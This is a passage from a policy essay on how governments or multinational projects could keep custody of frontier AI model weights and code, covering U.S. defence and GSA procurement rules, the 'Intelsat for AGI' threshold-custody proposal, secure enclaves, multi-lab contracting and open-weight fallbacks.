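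The F-35 fighter is a well-known case of a government depending on a supplier for information about its own equipment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *F-35 Aircraft* (2023) that the fleet could perform at least one of its missions only about 55% of the time in March 2023, well below the target. More than 10,000 components were waiting for repair. Military crews struggled with maintenance partly because they lacked technical data. Poor training and delays in setting up repair depots also contributed, so the backlog can't be attributed to missing data alone. It still shows how much harder it is to take over maintenance after years of relying on the manufacturer.

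The government can take some items later rather than everything at once. The older software rules, DFARS's *Computer Software, Computer Software Documentation, and Associated Rights*, describe two ways to do this. Under deferred delivery, the contract names an item and officials choose later when to receive it. Under deferred ordering, officials can ask for something they didn't list at the start.

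| Right | What it covers | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred delivery, clause 252.227-7026 | Items that the contract marks for deferred delivery | 2 years |
| Deferred ordering, clause 252.227-7995 (formerly 252.227-7027) | Data and software first created under the contract | 3 years |
| Later orders under federal statute | Technical data that meets certain conditions, but not software | 6 years |

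The 2026 text keeps the deferred ordering clause and its three-year limit. The two-year right comes from a clause in the older DFARS, *Deferred Delivery of Technical Data or Computer Software* (1988). DoD no longer lists that clause among its standard clauses for non-commercial software, although it still suggests "deferred delivery solutions" as something the parties can negotiate. Officials who want the right in a new contract should write it out in full.

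Deferred ordering is cheap because the government has already paid for the work. Under DFARS's *Deferred Ordering of Technical Data or Computer Software* (1988), the government pays the contractor only for converting, copying and delivering the material. But the clause covers only what the contractor generated under the contract, so in the earlier example the project could order the new graders and the improved weights, but not the pretraining code or the original weights.

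The six-year period is less useful than it looks because the standard text still has the three-year limit, a decade after the first proposal to extend it. The U.S. Code's *Rights in technical data* requires the department's regulations to provide for the six-year period where public money paid for at least part of the item, for purposes such as hiring a new supplier or upgrading a system. DoD (2016) proposed a rule to extend the ordering period and strengthen the government's rights. The National Defense Industrial Association, an industry group, later commented on another draft and recommended removing the new definitions from the ordering clause.

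These rules also fit AI development awkwardly. The time limits run from the end of the contract or from the acceptance of all items other than data and software, whichever is later. An AI contract may have no such items, so the parties should agree on a calendar date. More seriously, the 1988 ordering clause doesn't require the contractor to keep material that nobody has ordered yet. Labs save checkpoints often and delete many of them to free space. If officials waited two years to ask for the optimizer state, the lab might no longer have it. Deferred ordering is a reasonable way to get a grader that officials forgot to order, but a poor substitute for weekly delivery of checkpoints.

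### The duty to consider rebuilding the software

Congress tried to make officials think about these problems earlier. Section 871 of the 2018 defense authorization act, enacted in December 2017 and now codified at 10 U.S.C. 4576, applies when the Defense Department negotiates for noncommercial software. It requires the department to consider acquiring everything necessary to rebuild the software from its source code and libraries, test it, and install working copies on the relevant hardware.

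Rebuilding a model would require the training code, data, data schedule and settings. Testing it would require the evaluations and graders, and installing it would require the weights, tokenizer and inference code. Under the statute, what the contractor delivers should, as far as the department thinks appropriate, be in a usable digital format and not depend on outside code or data. If the contractor can't include something, it should provide enough documentation for others to understand how the delivery connects to it. For example, a lab that had trained on commercially licensed books could describe the collection and explain where to license it.

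The duty is only to consider these things "to the maximum extent practicable". An official who has considered buying the build tools and decided against it has complied. The section also covers only non-commercial software, so it may not apply to a lab that sells its model to the public. DoD (2023) did not publish the final rule until more than five years after Congress passed the act.

The 2026 changes moved most of the detail from the regulation into accompanying guidance, PGI 227.7103-18, which is unusually close to what a public AI project would need. DoD recommends considering periodic delivery of source code, scripts, build procedures, tools, databases, test results and data sets, timed to help a different contractor or the government take over. It lists escrow among the alternatives but treats it as a fallback, which may be useful when ordinary delivery or access isn't feasible or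 cost-effective.

### Disputes that remain

A government with its own copy can still end up in a dispute with the lab over whether officials can share the files. Contractors mark software they think the government should use only under restrictions. DoD officials can challenge a marking if they have reasonable grounds, but needing broader rights isn't enough by itself.

The contractor has 60 days to answer a challenge to a marking. The contracting officer then normally has another 60 days to decide, and can extend that period. If the contractor appeals, the government must respect the marking until the appeal ends, unless the agency head finds urgent or compelling reasons not to. A public project that challenged its old lab's markings on the day it chose a successor could easily lose four months before any appeal began.

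This is still better than having no files, because the project can keep using the model within the licence the lab claims applies, and nobody can switch it off by withdrawing access. Most of the delay is also avoidable. Companies have to list the restrictions they intend to claim when they bid, and DoD tells officials to resolve doubts about those claims before awarding the contract. For an AI project, that would mean agreeing beforehand which base model the lab will use, which training methods are private and who will pay for each new stage of training.

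### Would the best labs still bid?

Companies object that broad government rights drive away the firms with the most valuable private technology, and for frontier AI this is a serious problem. A lab may have spent billions of dollars on methods that it also uses to serve its commercial customers. Government purpose rights would forbid a rival from selling the lab's model, but they would do much less to stop the rival from using what its engineers learned by reading the code. The lab could sue over a copied file, but it would have trouble proving that the rival's next commercial model used an idea from the lab's data schedule.

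Some labs would stay away or hold back their best work, as with an escrow trigger for planned replacement, and the project would then own a worse model. DoD forbids its officials to make a company give up extra rights in privately developed software as a condition of winning a contract, but when comparing bids they may consider how much the company's restrictions would hamper the government. A lab with a slightly weaker model could therefore win by offering to let others continue work on it.

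The usual reply is that the government can pay for the rights it needs. DoD advises officials to buy extra rights for a future competition only if the savings are likely to exceed the cost. If competition would probably cut the cost of the next contract from $2 billion by 15%, the rights would be worth up to $300 million, plus the value of being able to leave a lab that had stopped reporting safety problems. For major weapon systems, the U.S. Code requires programme managers to consider an option to buy technical data later at a price fixed in the original contract. A public project could seek the same option for the original weights and pretraining code.

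The American debate seems to be moving in this direction. LexBlog reports that the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 omits the "right to repair" language some members of Congress wanted, but it expects that contractors may still be asked to sell government purpose rights, even in commercial products.

Another reply is to limit what the successor may do. The project could buy a licence that lets one named company run the old lab's base model and train it further, only for the project and only on the project's machines. Keeping the files on those machines would make them harder to copy, and a separate team could do the work so that fewer of the successor's commercial engineers saw the code. The lab might also accept a lower price if the successor received the pretraining code a year or two later, when the methods in it would be less valuable.

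Some would limit the government's rights to the work it paid for. This is the easiest restriction for a lab to accept and sounds the fairest, but it does the least to make the lab replaceable. The project could end up with the graders, the environments and an adapter for a model it doesn't have. A successor could save some money by reusing the graders and environments, but it would have to start again with its own base model.

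A public project that wants direct custody has to secure rights in the base model as well as the improvements. It should do so before it chooses a lab, while several labs are competing and each has a reason to keep its price down. Two years later, after the project has spent its training budget on one lab's weights, only that lab can sell it the missing rights.

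## The case for custody shared among several states

A government that keeps its own working copy of a frontier model no longer has to rely on the contractor lab, but its partners now have to rely on that government. It could run the model for its own purposes or refuse to let them use it. That may be acceptable if only one country paid, but if nine did, the other eight will want some assurance that the government holding the copy can't take sole control of the model.

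The philosopher William MacAskill set out a plan for shared custody, called "Intelsat for AGI", in a January 2026 Forethought note. MacAskill calls the note work in progress, does not plan to take it further and is sure that many of the details are wrong. But it gives specific percentages and voting rules, so readers can work out who could replace a lab.

### The Intelsat for AGI proposal

The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would invest money and agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its approval. The organisation would hire the labs, own their models, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt.

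MacAskill's proposal is named after Intelsat, an organisation that the US and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how an American company, COMSAT, managed the system and used competitive bidding to choose the companies that built the technology. The US had most of the votes but needed some allied support for important decisions. MacAskill wants a similar balance for AI.

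"If technically feasible", each founding member would receive part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Half of the project's data centres would be in the US and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. Forethought presents both measures as protection against the US taking full control of the data centres once the project has built AGI.

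### Who could block a change of lab?

The US would hold 52% of the equity and the eight other founders 15% between them. The plan reserves another 10% for countries in good standing, meaning those that don't train frontier models without permission. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%. Only countries could vote, in proportion to their equity.

Under the draft treaty, choosing the lab is a major decision that needs two thirds of the votes. The US could always block a change because everyone else together has at most 48%. Whether it could also force a change through depends on who buys the 23% and whether the reserved 10% carries votes, which the draft leaves unclear. The table assumes that equity without votes doesn't count towards the total.

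| Who votes | Total votes | US share | Votes the US needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine founders | 67 | 77.6% | None |
| Founders and the reserved 10% | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders and countries that bought the 23% | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All of these | 100 | 52% | 14⅔ |

In the first two cases, the US could choose a new lab over the objections of every other member. The second case could easily arise if companies bought all of the 23%. Opponents could stop the US only if more than 78 votes counted, and even then they would need more than the other founders' 15 votes. If all 100 votes counted, they would need more than 18 from later members as well.

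The result changes if the treaty counts all the equity, including shares that carry no vote. If only the founders voted, the US would need 14⅔ of the other founders' 15 votes, so any founder with an average stake of just under 2% could block the US. The wording of one sentence in the treaty could therefore decide whether Canada has a veto or no power.

Under the stricter rule in the note's main text, a major decision needs a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, or six out of nine. Four small founders, who together might own only 7.5% of the equity, could then block a change that the US wanted, but they couldn't force one that it opposed.

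The draft treaty mentions only vote share. It lists the choice of lab as a major decision, but the main text's examples of major decisions are the model's goals, the release of weights and deployment. If the choice of lab were an ordinary decision, the US could make it alone with its 52% of the vote. The founders would need to settle which kind of decision it is before signing, because American companies own all three labs that MacAskill names as possible contractors, and a US government that liked the existing lab could keep it in place for years.

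### How threshold custody works

MacAskill suggests storing the weights with Shamir's Secret Sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, or a similar method. Such arrangements are called threshold custody because a set number of key-holders must agree to open the file.

A computer first encrypts the deposit with a random 32-byte key. It splits the key into nine shares, gives one to each founder and deletes the original key. Any six shares can rebuild the key, while five reveal nothing about it. Every founder can keep a full copy of the encrypted file, since it is useless without the key.

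The method is easiest to see with a threshold of two. Suppose the key is 7. The computer draws a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each founder one point on it. Two founders with the points (1, 10) and (2, 13) can draw the line and read off the key. One founder alone can draw a line through the point at any slope, so the key could be anything. For a threshold of six, the computer uses a curve instead:

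*f*(*x*) = *K* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

*K* is the key and the five *a*'s are random numbers. The first founder gets *f*(1), the second gets *f*(2), and so on up to *f*(9). Six points determine the whole curve, and so *K*, but with five points there is still a matching curve for every possible key. (Real systems keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number, so that the size of a share gives nothing away.)

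The founders could still open the deposit if three of them lost their shares, but not if four refused to cooperate. The US would hold one of the nine shares, however much equity it owned. It could block any vote on a new lab, yet six other founders could open the deposit without it. Conversely, the board could vote to replace the lab, and four founders could then withhold their shares. The mathematics can't resolve either conflict, so the treaty would have to require founders to hand over their shares after a valid vote and forbid them to do so without one.

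Distributing nine new shares for every weekly deposit would be tedious. The project could instead create a pair of keys, one that locks files and one that opens them, and split only the opening key. The lab could then lock each week's deposit on its own. But once six founders rebuilt the opening key on a single machine, whoever controlled that machine could read every deposit locked with the pair. The founders would need to guard the machine closely and create a new pair of keys afterwards.

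### Pieces of a key or pieces of the model?

Giving each founder "part" of the encrypted weights could also mean cutting the file into nine pieces, which would be much worse. The project would need all nine, so a single founder could block a release and one ruined drive could destroy the backup. If the pieces were unencrypted or someone obtained the key, each founder would also have something of value.

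*Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) studied how much value a partial model has. The researchers trained networks to recognise images or play games, reset part of each network, and measured how much retraining it took to recover the original performance. They divided this by the amount of original training, so a result near zero means that the missing part can be replaced with relatively little training. The type and position of the missing layer mattered more than how many parameters it had.

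They also found that residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output, were easier to complete than other networks. Modern language models are residual networks. The exact figures won't apply to them, because the networks in the study were tiny by today's standards and the researchers tried only a few ways of retraining. Still, a state with eight ninths of a frontier model would probably find it cheaper to repair the model than to train a new one, whereas a state with five of the six shares it needed to rebuild a key would have gained nothing.

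The project could apply Shamir's method to the weights rather than the key, but every share would then be as large as the whole file. Nine shares of a 2 TB model would take up 18 TB, with little practical benefit.

### Controlling a model while it runs

Threshold custody protects only the stored copy of the weights. The contractor lab needs unencrypted weights in its chips' memory whenever it trains the model or serves users. If US officials took over the data centre, they would already have a working model and could ignore the founders' keys. The encryption in MacAskill's plan therefore can't serve its purpose unless the founders can also control the running copy.

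Researchers have proposed several ways of doing that.

| Method | How it shares control | Largest model tested | Ready for a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model splitting | Each party runs some of the layers | Small networks in 2018 | Weak protection |
| Secure multi-party computation | Parties calculate together on scrambled shares of the weights | 13 billion parameters | No, far too slow |
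| Homomorphic encryption | A computer calculates on numbers it can't read | 8 billion parameters | No, far too slow |
| Secure enclaves | A sealed part of a chip runs only approved software | 397 billion parameters on one server | Close, for serving users |
| Hardware model locking | Chips encrypt any weights that leave them | None | No, needs new chips |

Martic and colleagues proposed model splitting because it adds little computation, and any party could stop the model by switching off its layers. But each party could also try to retrain the layers it lacked. Distance would also slow the model. A signal in optical fibre would take about a fifth of a second to make a circuit of the nine founding countries, which is very roughly 40,000 km, so a model spread across all of them could produce at most five tokens a second in any one conversation.

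Secure multi-party computation gives much stronger protection because a share of the weights looks like random numbers, but it is extremely slow. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that one system needed about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. A 500-token answer would take nearly 42 hours at that rate. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 encrypted systems and found none that had run a model with more than 13 billion parameters. It projects that a model with 70 billion parameters would take minutes to hours per token.

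Homomorphic encryption has improved, but much of the work aims to hide users' prompts, whereas the founders would need to hide the weights from whoever runs the model. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that processed a 128-token input in 366 seconds, down from 1,652 seconds with an earlier design. It hides the prompt from the company running the model but leaves the weights readable on the server.

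Secure enclaves are the most practical option today. An enclave encrypts its memory with keys that the machine's owner can't read, and it issues a signed certificate identifying the software it is running. In principle, the founders could send their key shares only to an enclave whose certificate matched software they had approved. The weights would be readable only inside the enclave, and the software could require new shares every 30 days.

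This protection slows computing only slightly. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of about 1% to 3% when serving users on a well-configured system, and 10% to 13% in training. They work for Confidential.ai, an enclave company, and they measured speed on a single server without testing whether an attacker could get in. The server had eight chips with 183 GB of usable memory each, or 1.46 TB in total. Even Kimi K3's compact download is slightly larger than that, so a project would have to link several servers securely.

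Hardware model locking would build similar protection into the chips that train the model. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that several parties could jointly hold the decryption keys. They cite an estimate that the technology would take one to five years to develop, and acknowledge that locking would not stop the lab that trained the model from misusing it internally.

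### The enclave trials

In July 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still described shared control through enclaves as hypothetical. Later that year, the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) tried it with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. The institute wanted to test a model without revealing its questions, and Anthropic wanted to keep the weights secret. They put the questions and the weights into an enclave that ran only code both sides had approved.

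The trial was very small. It tested GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, on questions from five rows of a public biology dataset. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once the material was in place. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the test itself took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds of that, and the rest went on writing and approving the test, even though the model and data were already public.

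OpenMined concedes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 trial missed its central milestone because neither side had a real secret to protect. In a pilot two years later, both sides had real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that outside evaluators had tested a Gemini Flash Lite model without seeing its weights, using confidential questions that Google couldn't see.

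The pilot ran on a single chip in Google's cloud but still required a good deal of trust. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google couldn't replace all of its private software with open components in time, so one evaluator, the non-profit AVERI, accepted code that it couldn't fully inspect. Google also signed and checked the enclave's certificates, which another party would have to do in an arrangement between rival governments.

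These trials show that two organisations can share control of a short test. A public project would need to control a model for months while engineers changed the training code every day. Each change would produce a different certificate, and nine governments couldn't review them all. They could let a technical office approve routine changes, but the office would then hold much of the control the founders were trying to share. Sharing control of a finished model that only serves users would be easier, because its software changes less often.

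### Deadlock during a handover

Suppose the lab stops reporting safety problems and the project wants to replace it within a week. The board must reach a two-thirds majority, and six founders must then produce their shares. Deliberate refusal is probably a greater danger than slow officials. If each founder independently had a 90% chance of responding in time, at least six would do so about 99% of the time. But governments that benefit from the old lab, perhaps because it has promised them data centres, could refuse together.

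Forethought addresses the general worry about deadlock by proposing that other countries influence only a few decisions and that the US handle daily business. This would help the project run smoothly, but the draft treaty includes the choice of lab among those decisions.

The original Intelsat had a more useful voting rule. Important decisions needed the support of the US and another 12.5% of the votes. Forethought reports that for some decisions, including contracts, the extra share needed fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the European members could delay a contract but couldn't block it indefinitely.

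A similar rule could work for keys. The project could create a tenth share and leave it with a neutral escrow agent, who would release it only if the board had voted for a new lab and 30 days had passed. Five founders could then open the deposit with the agent's share. The agent could not open it alone, and blocking the handover would take five refusals instead of four.

None of this would help if the US were protecting the old lab. The founders could agree that the lab's contract ends after four years unless six of them vote to renew it, so four could end it without US consent. They could also name a reserve lab at the start and agree that it takes over automatically if the first one misses its safety reports for 30 days. The US would give up much of its veto, so it may refuse, but it would be easier to persuade before it had a particular lab to defend.

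Even an agreed change can be slow. Intelsat's permanent treaty, which took effect in 1973, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat, but the transition lasted until 1979.

### If the host state takes over

A US government that wanted sole control would already have half the world's data centres on its territory, and the lab would most likely be American. The government could also order that lab to stop serving foreigners, much as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

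The kill switches would let other founders stop the machines, but not erase copies the US had already made. MacAskill's note doesn't specify whether one founder could use the switches alone, which would let any of the nine halt the whole project. MacAskill admits the US might not accept this and suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those.

Enclaves would help least in this situation. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave's guarantees can fail if the computers' owner and the chipmaker cooperate. Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and the largest cloud companies are all American, so Washington could pressure both. It would also have physical access to the machines, and *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's enclaves, cites several recent papers on attacks that tamper with a computer's memory hardware. Enclaves should protect the founders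 fairly well from a dishonest employee or a curious lab, but not reliably from the host government.

A better argument for threshold custody is that it would stop the host from shutting everyone else out. If every founder had an encrypted copy and the US left the project, six of the other eight could open the latest deposit and continue the work in data centres outside the US. The US would still have the model but would no longer be the only country with it, which makes a takeover less attractive. The other founders would need a recent deposit and a lab able to use it, and both would be hard to arrange after the US had left.

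The US would have reason to object, because six allies could also open the file without its consent during an ordinary disagreement. It might demand that every release require the American share. The project could do this with a technically simple change, splitting the key into two halves, giving one to the US and dividing the other among the remaining eight states. But the US could then lock its partners out by withholding its half, so shared custody would no longer protect them from the country they were most worried about.

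### The missing code and data

MacAskill's plan puts only the weights in custody. The draft treaty doesn't require the lab to deposit its training code, data or graders, so six founders who opened the file would be in much the same position as someone who had downloaded an open-weight model.

The original Intelsat shared more, giving its members free access to all inventions and technical data. A comment on the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests that an AI project might share only some kinds of information, such as encrypted chunks of the weights. This would make it harder for the lab's methods to spread but leave the successor without much of what it needed.

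The simplest reply is that the treaty could require the lab to deposit the full set of files in encrypted form each week, since encryption works equally well on code and data. Different files could have different thresholds. Perhaps any three founders could open the safety evaluations and run logs, while opening the weights and training code would still take six. Founders could then investigate a suspected problem without exposing the model.

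The lab would probably object that much of its code predates the project. The founders would have to buy rights to that code, as a national government would under its own ownership rules. A larger shared deposit would also give thieves more to steal.

Sealing the files also makes deliveries harder to check. Under direct custody, project staff can load each week's delivery and notice a missing tokenizer within days. They couldn't open the file under threshold custody. An enclave could run the same test without showing anyone the weights, but six founders would have to approve the test software and release their shares to it.

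## The case for leaving the weights with the contractor

Escrow, direct custody and threshold custody all require a contractor lab to part with the files it most wants to protect. Some people think a public project should leave those files with the lab, pay to use its model, keep at least one other lab under contract, and move its work if the first lab disappoints.

A tax office that uses an AI model to check returns needs correct answers every day. To get them from its own copy, it would have to rent chips, hire engineers and keep the safety classifiers current, all of which the lab already does for many customers at once. The copy would also become outdated, because a model deposited in January 2027 would be unchanged in 2029, while a customer of the lab's service would probably have moved to a newer one by then.

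The US government already buys AI this way. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that federal agencies get 40% off Claude models and pay by the token, with no minimum purchase. An agency that later prefers a competitor's model can stop sending requests and pay nothing more.

### What the US government asked for in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy through, spent much of 2026 drafting a standard contract clause for AI. The drafts are the clearest record of what a government asks for when it buys a model that the lab also sells to other customers.

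The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out on 6 March. It would have given the government an irrevocable, royalty-free licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" until the contract ended. The lab couldn't have withdrawn the licence before then, but the government would have had nothing to use afterwards. The draft also barred the system from refusing requests because of the lab's own policies, but it didn't require the lab to retrain the model to comply.

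The lab would keep the base model. The government would own "custom developments", meaning anything the lab made specifically for it under the contract, including fine-tuned models, and the lab couldn't use them for other customers. This raises the same difficulty as the Defense Department's rules, because a fine-tuned model is mostly the base model, and GSA didn't explain how to separate the two.

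The lab had to provide tools for exporting the government's conversations, documents and knowledge bases, but GSA's list of exports didn't include fine-tuned weights. When the contract ended, the lab had to delete every copy of the government's data and custom developments, including backups, unless officials told it otherwise in writing. So if an agency paid for a fine-tuned model and forgot to ask for the weights, the lab would have to destroy the only copy of something the agency owned. The deletion rule is a sensible way to protect government secrets, but whoever wrote it probably didn't consider how another company would continue the work.

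GSA published a narrower draft on 17 June after companies objected. It dropped both the "any lawful purpose" licence and the ban on refusals, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). The replacement, quoted in the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, limits the licence to the work in the contract or order and to the model's commercially available features. The law firm Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes a new protection under which contractors don't have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets.

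| | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose, until the contract ends | Only the work described in the contract or order |
| Base weights | The lab keeps them | The lab keeps them and need not disclose them |
| Fine-tuned versions | The government owns them | The government still owns custom developments |
| End of contract | The lab deletes government data and custom developments | The lab still deletes government data |

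The June draft also made it harder for an agency to negotiate better terms. Under the March draft, an agency and a lab could have agreed on different terms for intellectual property and data export in a single order. Pullin and colleagues point out that the June draft dropped this option and required the contracting officer's written authorisation for any adjustment.

GSA announced the final version on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October, according to the law firm Covington's blog, *Inside Government Contracts*. Like the Defense Department's 2026 text, it is a class deviation, so it applies until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. GSA has not announced dates for the formal rulemaking.

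The final clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time. If the government ends a contract for cause, the lab's liability for the cost of removing the system can't exceed 25% of the affected order. Will lists many changes from the June draft, but no new right to weights. The law firm Wiley Rein's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, says the definition of the contractor's background material now covers anything the contractor developed independently of the contract, as well as anything it had beforehand. A lab that improved its base model with its own money during the contract could rely on that wording to keep the improvements.

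The most useful exit terms concern changes of model. Under the March draft, labs would make reasonable efforts to offer a new major version alongside the old one for at least 30 days before withdrawing the old one, and the government could run its own secret tests at any time. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava 2026), a blog post about the final clause, recommends that private buyers copy the clause's combination of notice, access to the new model and tests they run themselves. These terms help a customer decide whether to accept the same lab's next model, but they don't enable another company to continue the old one.

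GSA was buying finished products, so its clause is weak evidence about what a government should demand when it pays for a new frontier model. But GSA is a very large customer that began by asking for sweeping rights of use, and even its broadest draft didn't ask for the base weights.

### Several labs instead of a stored copy

A public project without its own copy of a model can protect itself by being able to switch labs. Suppose it splits its work evenly between two labs with models of similar quality. If one triples its price, the project can move everything to the other within weeks. The first lab knows this, so it will probably not triple the price. A stored copy gives much weaker protection against a gradual decline in service, since the project would be unlikely to set up its own data centre just because answers had become 10% slower.

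A contract with a second lab can also help in cases where escrow can't. When the June 2026 export controls cut off Anthropic's models, a foreign customer that already had such a contract could have moved its work the same day. But if both labs are American, a broader order could cut off both, so a project with foreign members would want at least one supplier outside the United States.

For this to work, the project has to keep what it builds portable. It should own its evaluations, practice tasks and graders, store its prompts and documents in standard formats, and test both labs' models regularly. Owning only the graders may be enough if a second lab has a suitable base model, because that lab can use them to train its own model. Otherwise, the graders are of little use to the project on their own. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude is a recent example of a government switching to other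 labs' models.

A public project may eliminate its own alternatives if it gives one lab most of the project's computing power. That lab's model should then pull ahead, and the other labs will no longer offer an equal replacement.

A rough calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. If one lab has *r* times as much computing power as another and their methods are equally good, the smaller lab needs

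*t* = log *r* / log 3

years to match the larger lab's current model. The same formula gives the delay to the larger lab from not having the whole budget.

| Split between two labs | How far the second lab is behind | Delay to the first lab from sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | About 4 months | About 6 months |
| 75% and 25% | 1 year | About 3 months |
| 90% and 10% | 2 years | About 1 month |

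The threefold rate is an assumption, and labs with large commercial businesses would have their own computing power, which would narrow the gaps. But whatever the exact figures, a project that wants a close substitute has to slow its best lab down, whereas storing that lab's files takes almost no computing power.

MacAskill's plan would make the problem worse. Its training runs would be three to ten times larger than any others, which at the same rate would put outside labs one to two years behind. If the member countries then voted to replace the lab and had no copy of its model, they would have to choose among companies that had spent years training much smaller models.

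The multi-supplier argument is strong for a government that buys roughly what everyone else can buy, but weak for a project meant to build something nobody else has, unless the project pays for a serious second lab from the start. A small retainer would not be enough, because the second lab's engineers need experience with large training runs and enough chips to do them.

### Would open weights make custody unnecessary?

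If anyone can download a model, nobody needs to set aside a copy in case the supplier fails. A project built on open weights would have no release trigger to argue about and no key to divide among governments. It could replace the company running the model with any other that had enough chips and a licence where one was needed.

In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI from government under GSA's clause. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that a company's obligations should depend on whether it handles government data, not on who built the model. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, said the duties that the June draft would pass on to open-weight developers were unworkable. In *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology*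 (2026), ACT asked GSA to exempt open-weight developers that don't host services.

These companies' argument also applies to custody, although they wanted access to the federal market and weren't proposing to replace a contractor lab. If a government can hold the hosting company responsible for its data, it doesn't need a continuing relationship with the model's developer and can change hosts without asking the developer for anything.

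GSA accepted part of this. Under the final clause, contractors don't have to pass its requirements on foreign control down to the suppliers of "fully open" models, but this exception doesn't cover models with only open weights. A fully open model is defined as one whose architecture, weights, training and data-processing code, and datasets are all publicly available for inspection. These materials are close to the deposit a successor would want, but they leave out the optimizer state, the run logs and probably many of the graders.

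Open-weight models also trail the best closed models by some months on recent measurements. That gap matters to a project that exists to lead the field, though it may not matter to the tax office. Security rules also exclude some of the strongest open-weight models. Kimi K3 comes from a Chinese company, and under the June draft contractors were to use American-controlled models as far as possible. According to Venable, the draft also ruled out models developed, managed or operated by an adversary foreign government. An agency might run Kimi K3 safely on isolated machines, but its officials would still have to show that the model met the rules.

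The project could instead require the contractor lab to publish what it builds. This would make the lab fairly easy to replace, but it would also give the model to everyone else, including hostile governments and criminals, and the project couldn't take it back. If the model had dangerous abilities in biology or cyberattacks, few members would accept this to make a contract easier to end.

An open model is still useful as a fallback that limits what the lab can charge. Suppose the lab's service is worth $1 billion a year to the project, and an open model would be worth $700 million but cost $100 million to run. The project could get a net benefit of $600 million without the lab, so it should leave if the lab's price rises above $400 million. With no fallback, the lab could in principle charge almost the full $1 billion. The fallback limits the price less as the lab's model improves relative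 to the open one.

### Would labs hold back their best models?

Labs might keep their best work from a project that has broad rights to their files, which is also a reason to buy a service instead. Under a service contract, a lab can offer its newest model without giving anyone the means to reproduce it.

Companies gave similar warnings about GSA's clause, even though it didn't require them to deliver base weights. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the proposed terms could have a chilling effect and deprive the government of the best commercial products. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. According to Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), the Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, still thought parts of the final version could discourage technology companies from selling to the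 public sector.

Sellers always have a reason to say that tougher terms will drive them away, so their objections are weak evidence of what they would do. Many of the objections also concerned political neutrality, foreign components and the handling of data. Eight days after the final clause took effect, Wilkinson reported that Anthropic had expanded its discount for federal agencies. But a request for complete training code would threaten a lab's main business far more directly than anything GSA proposed, so the same labs might well refuse it.

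### Investors and the fear of expropriation

Investors also worry that a government might take a successful model by force. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, and courts normally measure this by market value. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. If the government copied a lab's weights, the lab would still have its own copy, but much of a secret's value comes from competitors not having it.

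A right to compensation may not reassure investors much, because frontier models have no ordinary market price and a lawsuit could take years. Suppose they are considering a $10 billion training run that should produce a model worth $15 billion. They see a 20% chance that the government will take the model and pay only $5 billion. Their expected return is then

0.8 × $15 billion + 0.2 × $5 billion = $13 billion

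The run is still worth funding. But if the chance of a taking rises to 50%, the expected return falls to $10 billion and the profit disappears. The risk of a taking should deter investors only because they might be underpaid, since it wouldn't affect their decision if they were certain of receiving the full $15 billion.

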